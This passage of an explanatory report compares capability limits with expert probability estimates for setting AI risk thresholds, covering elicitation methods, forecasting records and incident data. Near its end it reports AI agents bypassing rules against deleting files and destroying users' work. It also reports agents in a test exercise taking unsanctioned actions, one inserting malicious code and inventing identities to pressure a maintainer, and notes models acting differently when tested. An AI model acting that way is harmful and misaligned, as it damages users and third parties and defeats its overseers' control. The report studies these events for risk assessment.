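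In August 2026 the company had to apply the higher level to Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The company classed the model as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

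All three statements concern what Astra can do, and none is a probability of harm. OpenAI still relied on its specialists' judgement, as well as its test scores, to decide which level applied.

The phrase "cannot rule out" lets a company be careful without giving a number. Safeguards apply unless the company can show that the model does not need them, but the phrase does not specify how much doubt is enough. One company might use it when it sees a 1% chance that a model has reached the level, and another only at 40%. In Lohn's terms, readers learn that Plausibility is not close to zero but learn nothing about Belief.

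The same wording appeared earlier in decisions about biological risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Each signatory decided that its model may have reached the company's limit for biological risk and introduced the matching safeguards as a precaution.

Companies are less clear about why a given safeguard is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies partly on whether risk modelling shows that each capability limit and its safeguards together keep risk within what the company tolerates. One company, which had promised sufficient protective measures to continue development and deployment "in a safe manner", scored 10% on this criterion. The assessors wanted it to define that phrase and explain why risk would stay acceptable once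 a model passed the limit. This score doesn't show how other companies would do.

Most experts in the survey on thresholds agreed that a company should publicly disclose when a model exceeds a limit, but they did not agree on what else it should do. For biological risks, GovAI recommends that providers link each capability limit to a named response in advance, which would stop a company from deciding how to respond only after a model exceeds the limit. GovAI also recommends that providers report in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks.

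In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion risks outside its framework, through rules for how its models behave and limits on political campaigning. Three months later, the EU's Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so OpenAI needs risk tiers for it in some other document.

### What a framework written for the Code might contain

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, drafted its example framework for an imaginary developer in August 2025, a month after the final Code appeared. It based the draft mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter but warned that the draft may not fully comply and that its safeguards may not be enough.

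In the draft, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half of the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities, monitor use for crime, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and protect it from theft.

The passage on risk estimation is much shorter. The developer promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm by "state-of-the-art methods", in numbers, words or both. One sample scenario is a ransomware campaign that causes more than "$X billion" in damage, with X left for the company to fill in. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer considers its tests, risk modelling, the scale and probability of harm, and a safety margin, but METR gives no rule for weighing them. For the model's overall risk, METR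 points to outside examples, including a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The draft has blanks for percentages only in its forecast of when the company will reach its next tier. A company could therefore complete the document without giving the chance of harm as a number, and the Code also allows this.

METR justifies the eight-hour tier on the grounds that a model at that level could carry out damaging attacks at or below the cost of hiring specialists. This argument doesn't need a probability, but it assumes that the price of skilled labour is what holds attackers back. Some of the ransomware experts in SaferAI's cyber study doubted that assumption. METR also cautions that benchmark scores don't clearly map to real-world harm.

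For biology, the draft presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well on biological benchmarks as the three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much AI helps people, could overturn the presumption. This default is cautious, but it uses the doubts of three companies as the standard for judging other companies' models.

METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank for developers to define, and the Code does not let signatories replace capability tiers with other criteria for this risk. A provider would have to find something measurable, such as how far a model shifts people's opinions in an experiment, and then judge how much shifting is too much.

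### Whether a capability limit hides an estimate

Murray and colleagues argue that capability limits measure only a source of risk, and that analyses based on capabilities often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how harm comes about. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability limits mostly capture the possibility of harm, and that companies find it harder to justify and calibrate safeguards not directly linked to a concrete harm scenario.

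The argument that a release decision implies a view of the risk applies equally to a capability limit. Koessler and colleagues accept something close to this, since they argue that companies without an explicit risk limit still decide implicitly how much risk to take. In the ransomware table, for example, a provider that sets its limit at eight-hour tasks when 20 groups are active accepts EUR 350 million of damage a year, even if nobody at the company has calculated the figure. Supporters of capability limits can therefore claim only to use expert probabilities at a different time, not to avoid them.

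The two sides disagree less than they seem to. SaferAI's method also starts from a benchmark score and looks up the level of risk that experts previously assigned to it. If a provider used the same expert answers for both methods, a capability limit and a risk estimate would lead to the same decision on every model. But if companies improved their defences, or ten more gangs entered the trade, a fresh risk estimate would change, while the capability limit would stay the same until somebody revised it.

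That stability lets developers know in advance which safeguards a model will need, and outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can reconstruct a panel's reasoning. But a limit can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) accepts that capability tests will probably remain one of the most important parts of setting limits, but argues that no single element is enough. It proposes combining several in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which new evidence about one event changes the probabilities of the others. Weaker hospital defences would then raise the estimated risk even if the model's test scores had not changed.

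Capability limits are also less useful once a model has exceeded them, because they can establish that it needs safeguards but not that the safeguards are strong enough. METR's draft asks a developer to verify that thousands of hours of attempts cannot produce a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets round all of a model's protections. Even if the model passes this demanding test, someone still has to judge how much harm is likely.

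The invented provider would face this problem with a model that solves eight-hour tasks. Suppose attackers stopped by the safeguards still have their usual 2% chance of success. With 20 groups, the safeguards would have to stop at least 40% of attempts to use the model to keep damage within EUR 250 million. If the experts had put the chance of getting in at 100% instead of 70%, the safeguards would have to stop about 63%. The release decision therefore depends on the experts' estimate again, which the capability limit was supposed to prevent. As more models reach the upper tiers, as Astra did, providers will have to rely more heavily on such estimates.

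Capability limits are poorly suited to some risks. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of risks to fundamental rights, which tests of a model's performance may not reveal. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants, for instance, depends greatly on who uses it and for what.

Koessler and colleagues leave room for disagreement about how much an estimate should count when it conflicts with a test result. One workable answer is that a high estimate could lead a provider to add safeguards to a model that tested below a tier, but a low estimate could not excuse the provider from the safeguards a tier requires. A provider would then gain nothing by persuading its experts to lower their figures at release, though it could still gain by persuading them earlier, when it sets the limits.

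That is a strong argument for having someone other than the company make the first choice. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk limits and ask them to explore the subject. The Code requires signatories to justify their tiers but sets no level of acceptable harm, so each company still chooses its own.

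## How accurate expert probabilities have proved

Every approach described so far relies partly on expert judgement, so the accuracy of that judgement matters. In fields where outcomes eventually become known, expert panels have been fairly accurate, though much depends on how the organisers combine the experts' answers. The record on AI is short, and experts have both underestimated and overestimated what models can do. Models passed a difficult biology test years before most experts expected, but helped beginners in a laboratory less than most experts expected.

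### How to score a probability

A single forecast of 20% is compatible with either outcome, so an analyst has to check many forecasts together. One check is calibration. Another is the Brier score. The analyst takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose criminals make ten attempts to break into networks and two succeed:

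- Expert A says 20% every time: (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16
- Expert B says 90% for the two that succeed and 10% for the other eight: (2 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.01

Expert A is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the attempts succeeded, but cannot tell which attempts are more likely to succeed. Expert B is slightly too cautious, since none of the attempts B rated at 10% succeeded, but scores far better. A provider deciding where to put its safeguards would find B's estimates much more useful.

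Many inputs to a risk model are amounts, such as the damage per attack, and an expert gives a range for each. If she says she is 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten of her ranges should contain the true value.

### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who spent much of his career at Delft University of Technology, built a method of elicitation around checking experts' accuracy. Before the experts turn to the questions that matter, they answer test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For one test question for the CDC, the American public health agency, experts had to estimate how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200.

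For each question, an expert states a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four zones with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over twenty questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values fall in the four zones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the formula that turns any departure from this pattern into a score. Roughly, the score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table applies the formula to four invented experts.

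| True values inside the expert's 90% ranges | How the twenty values fall in the four zones | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 16 of 20 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 14 of 20 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 12 of 20 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 |

An expert could capture every true value by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The organisers multiply this score by the calibration score to get each expert's weight, and drop anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration. If the last expert in the table scored twice as high for narrowness as the expert whose ranges contained 16 true values, her weight would still be about one-fiftieth of that expert's.

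### The record of the Cooke studies

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 such studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. To test whether some experts are really better than others or just luckier, they first shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones in ways that chance would produce less than once in a million times. Cooke added in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, that skill does not correlate with citations or status. A provider that recruits the most eminent experts therefore does little to ensure accuracy.

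Accuracy also depends on how organisers combine the answers. In the 49 studies, the simplest method, averaging the experts' middle values, had a typical error 1.46 times as large as pooling their whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 46% and 65%, although the errors shrank by about 32% and 39%. Switching from equal to performance weights removed only about 12% of the remaining error. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling their whole distributions, which any provider could do without writing test questions.

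The ground beef question shows why pooling helps. The average of the 48 experts' middle values was 533, while the middle values of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot but barely change the middle value of a pooled distribution. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is worse still, because it can produce a narrow range that every expert considers wrong.

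SaferAI's simulation pools the answers in a way that avoids this mistake. However, its headline result is the average damage, and the average of a pool is the average of the experts' own averages, so one extreme expert can still pull it as far as before. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke found that expert point forecasts contain so many huge errors that averaging more of them may not give a stable result. Reporting the median would help, but it would play down the rare disasters that a regulator worries about most.

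Even the best pools were often far from the true value. With performance weights, 94 of 569 forecasts came within 10% of it, compared with 81 under equal weights. But 28 of the performance-weighted forecasts missed by at least five times the true value. An error that large could easily reverse a decision that depends on whether an estimate exceeds a limit.

### Whether the weights deserve their reputation

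Early comparisons judged the weights on the same test questions used to set them, an obvious flaw that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. Cooke and colleagues therefore used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. The weighted pool still beat the equally weighted pool in 42 of the 49 studies, and its combined score was typically about 1.6 times as high.

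That score combines calibration and narrowness, and the weighted pool scored higher because its ranges were narrower. Its average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for the equal pool. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5, so the pooled 90% ranges seem to have held the true value about as often as they should. But studies averaged twelve test questions, of which only two or three were held back to check calibration, and so few are unlikely to reveal ranges that are somewhat too narrow.

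For an engineer who wants a usable estimate, much narrower ranges are worth slightly worse calibration. But a provider setting a safety margin needs the top of the range to be high enough, and the studies provide no reason to prefer performance weights for that purpose.

Small numbers of questions make individual experts' scores less reliable too. An expert whose ranges contain only 60% of the true values scores 0.006 over twenty questions, as in the table, but 0.10 over ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the psychologists Bolger and Rowe, who think ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

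Calleo adds that test questions are often related. If all of them concerned last year's ransomware attacks, and police had unexpectedly broken up the largest gang, every expert would miss in the same direction on many questions, and the formula would count that one surprise many times. In his simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The problem would probably be worse than usual for test questions about AI, because one unexpectedly good model can raise the scores on a whole set of benchmarks.

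### Forecasts about AI and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute has produced the most useful evidence on AI. Its 2025 study, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

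The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. The panel also considered thirteen capabilities that AI models might gain. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems that arise in experiments. The median expert put the yearly chance at 1.5% if a model could do that. The generalists gave similar answers.

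Most participants thought models would not match top virologists until after 2030. But in tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably reached a second of the listed capabilities. If a provider had used the panel's 0.3% as its estimate, it would have relied on an outdated assumption about what models could do. The experts' answers implied that the risk was now five times as high.

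The institute soon tested forecasters a second time, against a randomised trial. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The trial measured how many people completed all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions 77 people had made in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

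| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30), median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17), median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two groups were nearly equal in size and had about five and four successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, the true rate for a group with four successes is probably between 1% and 13%, so 27% was clearly too high.

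Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate and the superforecasters' the most accurate, while cautioning that the groups were small. That is right for the success rates, but a provider needs to know how much the model adds. Judging by the medians, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed, but their estimate of AI's relative effect was closer to the result than the superforecasters' was.

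Experts expected AI to progress more slowly than it did in one study and overestimated it in the other, but they were forecasting different things. A model can answer written questions about failed experiments better than virologists do, and a beginner may still fail in the lab with its advice. A forecast of harm depends partly on what a model can do and partly on what people can do with its help, and experts can be wrong about either.

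Forecasters may not treat these links as their own conditional answers imply. The earlier panel gave a baseline of 0.3% for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak, and 1.5% if a model passed the virology test. By August 2025, when Active Site approached the institute, o3 had passed the test, yet the 77 forecasters gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The two panels had different members, the later question also covered outbreaks costing $1 trillion, and some of the 77 may not have known about the test result. Still, the matching estimates are a reason to be careful with statements of the form "if the model reaches X, the risk is Y", which risk models like SaferAI's depend on.

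The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. After learning the result, the forecasters expected a repeat to find a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those are modest increases, and Parry and colleagues note that AI performance on benchmarks has been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations. If the same happens with laboratory skill, these forecasts will prove too low.

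### How far apart the experts are

Errors of this size are small compared with the disagreement about rare harms. In one of the institute's studies, the two groups whose estimates Lohn compared differed 250-fold on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The sceptical group put it at 0.1% and the worried group at 25%. The median superforecaster in another study put it at 0.38%.

For the outbreak in 2028, a much nearer and better defined event, the middle half of the 77 forecasters' answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. As with SaferAI's ransomware figures, almost any limit a regulator might set would probably fall within this range.

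The gap between groups narrows when forecasters can consult a record of past events. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower chances of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The difference was smallest for natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% and 0.85%. Both groups could start from the same record of many past natural pandemics.

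For the largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 AI specialists from 37 countries to assess many risks in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so the number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses.

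If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly fifteen times the biology panel's 0.3%. Much of that gap comes from differences between the questions. The Delphi category includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and it counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe even if no one dies. The threshold was $10 billion in pilot tests, but the researchers raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. Quoting the 21% without the definition could badly mislead a regulator.

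The averages also don't show how much the experts differed. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 15.1% to 27.5% around the 21%, but this describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual answers, which can be far wider. For example, if nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9%. The experts agreed fairly well on the typical level of harm but disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed most about risks without precedents, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals, and had more to base their estimates on for cybercrime.

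More rounds did not remove these differences. Saeri and colleagues gave participants charts of the group's answers and their written reasons, and conclude that the method exposed the disagreements without resolving them. To save effort, they also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made leaving an estimate alone the easiest choice. In the laboratory study, by contrast, the forecasters' range for the outbreak narrowed notably after they had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial's result seems to have moved people in a way that reading colleagues' opinions did not, although the two influences cannot be separated in this study.

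Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that the experts had no forecasting track record and may worry more than their peers, since some volunteered. Yet Saeri and colleagues also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many existing risk frameworks. Applying those frameworks this way requires 10% to mean something close to one time in ten, and nobody has checked that here. The survey is better evidence of which risks deserve study first than of whether any of them is acceptable.

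### How much carries over to a provider's panel

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. This is plausible when the questions are similar, such as when a food scientist estimates last year's salmonella count and then next year's. An AI provider would need test questions similar to questions about attacks using a model it has not yet released.

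The laboratory study offers rare evidence on how well selecting forecasters by their past accuracy might work. Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters on twelve questions about the trial whose answers they now knew, and picked the best fifth, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median probability for the outbreak was 0.18%, against 0.3% for all forecasters. The middle half of its answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, about a 70-fold range. Selecting the forecasters who had predicted the trial well narrowed the disagreement about the outbreak somewhat, but most of it remained. Nobody will know until after 2028 whether the better forecasters were also closer on the outbreak, and a year without an outbreak would barely help to distinguish 0.18% from 1%.

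The record also does not show whether a provider should raise or lower its experts' figures. The Code's safety margin is supposed to reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and for biology the obvious candidates are the two studies above. A provider would raise the figures if it looked only at the virology test and lower them if it looked only at the laboratory trial. The sensible course is to keep separate records for separate kinds of judgement: how soon models will reach a capability, how much that capability helps a real person, and how often people who have that help will cause harm.

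Providers could start building the first two records now by asking their panels to predict benchmark scores and trial results in advance. With a few dozen questions that do not all depend on the same model, they could weight experts by performance, or at least notice those whose uncertainty ranges are much too narrow. The third record is much harder to build, at least for the most serious harms. Righetti had to assume how many people would try to start an epidemic in a given year, and no laboratory trial can test experts' estimates of that number.

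## What frequency data could show instead

People who distrust expert probabilities often want regulators to rely on records of past events, which exist for some AI harms but can replace only some of the experts' work. Cyberattacks on companies are common enough for analysts to count the successful ones, though they seldom count the failures. Biological attacks are so rare that a period without one shows only that they aren't common. Researchers have found many minor loss-of-control incidents but no catastrophe.

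### How much a quiet record proves

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that performing an operation many times without a disaster doesn't prove it is safe. Such a record only puts an upper limit on the risk, which is about 3 divided by the number of operations, with 95% confidence. This rule of three also applies to years without an attack.

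Suppose the chance of an attack is p in every year, and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The ceiling is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 20 years without an attack, the ceiling is 3 ÷ 20, or 15% a year. (The exact answer is 13.9%, since the shortcut works best with more than 30 years of data.) The true chance could still be 10% or one in a million. The rule also doesn't establish a 95% probability that the true chance is below 15%, because that probability depends on what else the analyst knows about attacks.

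Ruling out smaller risks takes far longer. The table includes the two yearly chances that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for a major human-caused epidemic.

| To show that the yearly chance is below | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | 20 |
| 1.5% (the experts' figure if a model matches top virologists) | 200 |
| 0.3% (the experts' baseline) | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

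Analysts can shorten the wait by watching many separate cases at once. If 10,000 companies go a year without a certain kind of attack, the ceiling on the attack rate is 0.03% per company per year. This assumes that attacks on different companies are independent, which might stop being true if a new AI model helped criminals attack all of them in the same month. Analysts can't use this method for a worldwide epidemic, because there is only one case to watch.

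A ceiling can also mislead if an analyst uses it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn girl who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results in the same screening programme. Using the rule of three's ceiling as the false alarm rate put the chance that she was ill at only about 2%, compared with about 5% using the paper's best estimate of that rate. The seemingly cautious ceiling understated the risk because it made a false alarm a more likely explanation.

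An AI provider could make the same mistake when choosing a baseline. Righetti estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, nearly a sevenfold increase. If a provider instead used as its baseline the 15% upper bound from 20 years without such an epidemic, the same rise of 0.85 percentage points would look like an increase of about 6%.

### Years without the model in them

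The rule of three assumes the same risk every year. Thirty years without an event would put the upper bound on the annual probability at 10%, but only for a world without the new model. The provider has to estimate the difference between Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%, but both are far below that bound, so the record cannot distinguish between them.

Once a provider releases the model, the record for the new conditions starts from zero. Three months without an attack would put the upper limit on the rate at 3 ÷ 0.25, or 12 attacks a year, which rules out almost nothing. By the time anyone has a longer record, the provider will probably have replaced the model.

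Even a large and recent record can be out of date. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm when American users sought support. Extrapolating from OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT, it puts the share of such responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Its totals for the whole year imply an average of about a third. A regulator who judged the December model by that average would have overstated its failure rate about fourfold. If a new model helped attackers more than its predecessors did, an average of past results would instead understate its risk.

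### Counting cyberattacks

Cybercrime has by far the best records of the Code's four specified risks. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), part of the telecoms company's yearly report on data breaches, covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The previous edition covered 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches. The increase of about 80% in recorded breaches is not a reliable estimate of the actual increase, because the organisations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year and the figures include only incidents that somebody reported and investigated.

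A success rate also requires a count of failures, which victims seldom report. In Verizon's figures for large financial firms, breaches made up about 96% of recorded incidents in the latest year, but attackers don't succeed that often. Mengesha and colleagues think that firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators mostly after a breach. SaferAI's cyber study cites a security company's estimate of 1,925 attacks per organisation per week in early 2025, and notes that such totals could include automated scans for weak points in a company's website. Dividing successes by a total like that would give a rate close to zero. The 2% in the invented ransomware scenario falls between these two rates, and neither record can confirm it.

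The same data can also show opposite trends, depending on which firms are counted. Verizon recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to noise. They concluded that public evidence could not establish whether AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms were doing more harm per attack.

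Attributing attacks to AI is harder still. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that an industry group observed 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. ChatGPT appeared more than two years into that period, so AI cannot explain the whole increase. The FBI began to report separately on AI in its 2025 crime figures. About 4,400 of some 73,000 investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, and these accounted for $632 million of the $8.65 billion in losses. But victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and older surveys suggest that only about one in twenty victims of mass-market fraud complains to a consumer body or the authorities.

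Specialists in cyber losses face similar problems even when AI is not involved. According to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), researchers have widely studied the cost of such losses but still mostly estimate their likelihood qualitatively.

Better records make it possible to estimate crash rates for self-driving cars. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. Crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Part of the mileage is extrapolated from company announcements, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the rate probably did fall.

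Nobody publishes a measure of criminals' use of AI models comparable to vehicle mileage, but providers can see some of that use. Verizon's latest report drew on Anthropic's records of 793 users whom the company had confirmed as malicious between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical user had sought help with about 15 distinct attack techniques. The count excludes malicious users whom Anthropic failed to catch and those who used another company's model. Still, the number of attackers was one of the inputs on which the experts in SaferAI's ransomware study disagreed most, and a provider with such records could at least tell its expert panel how many it had found.

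Verizon's overall assessment is still that criminals use AI to do familiar things faster. If so, past attacks are a better guide to future ones than they would be if a model invented new kinds of attack.

### Loss of control

Until recently, evidence that AI systems deceive users or evade their control came mainly from experiments. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations posted on X for cases in ordinary use. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. In some, AI agents bypassed rules against deleting files and destroyed users' work.

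Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Growing use might explain it, but the researchers could not test this because they could not count the agents running without trouble.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where the three work, now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye (2026) reported a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far, most of them posted by software developers. The observatory thinks this is too low, because it counts only incidents that a user noticed, recognised as important and posted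 about on X.

The July rise could also be partly due to closer attention. Drug researchers call this surveillance bias. A drug can seem to cause more side effects simply because doctors more closely monitor the patients who take it (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). News of the summer's break-ins by AI agents may similarly have made users more alert.

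A perfect count of minor incidents would still be weak evidence of how likely catastrophes are. Suppose each of the 698 incidents had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe. Since none did, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on that chance of 3 ÷ 698, or about 0.4%. Across all 698 incidents, that amounts to an upper bound of three catastrophes in six months. The bound would be the same if the researchers had found 70 incidents or 70,000, none of them catastrophic. The incidents are better evidence of how agents go wrong, which helps experts write realistic risk scenarios.

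Advocates of counting also turn to experts where records are lacking. Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurement, then estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert elicitation. They recommend giving no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That rule would exclude some of the most careful figures available. Both the range for SaferAI's ransomware scenario and the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak in 2028 span a factor of about 200.

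The rule suits researchers who track trends, since they can wait for better data. A signatory can't use it in place of an estimate, because Measure 3.4 requires one. But the signatory could reasonably use the same cut-off as a warning that its estimate is too uncertain to support a release.

### From a test rate to a harm rate

Tests also produce frequencies, and much faster than waiting for real incidents. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

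Ten out of 122 is about 8%, but this average conceals large differences between the seven models that AISI tested.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

By the rule of three, the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% in the same exercise, so it doesn't establish that the other models are safe. The runs were also not fully independent, so ten of them contain less information than ten unrelated cases would. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left.

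The 8% is also a rate of behaviour under particular conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. To turn the 8% into a rate of harm, a regulator would need to know how often people run these models in similar conditions, how often the agents' actions succeed and how much damage follows. Of these, the exercise measured only the success rate, and very roughly. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, and even if all of them had failed independently, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 15%.

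Real use could be safer than the test, because the public versions of these models have filters. It could also be more dangerous, because people use models far more often than anyone can test them. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 runs would probably never appear in 122 runs, but a million runs a day would produce it about 100 times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

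A regulator can conclude from the 8% rate that the behaviour can occur without anyone asking for it and is not extremely rare under these conditions. Repeating the exercise with the filters on, or with tighter internet controls, would show how much each safeguard reduces the rate. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

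### Revising the experts' figure after release

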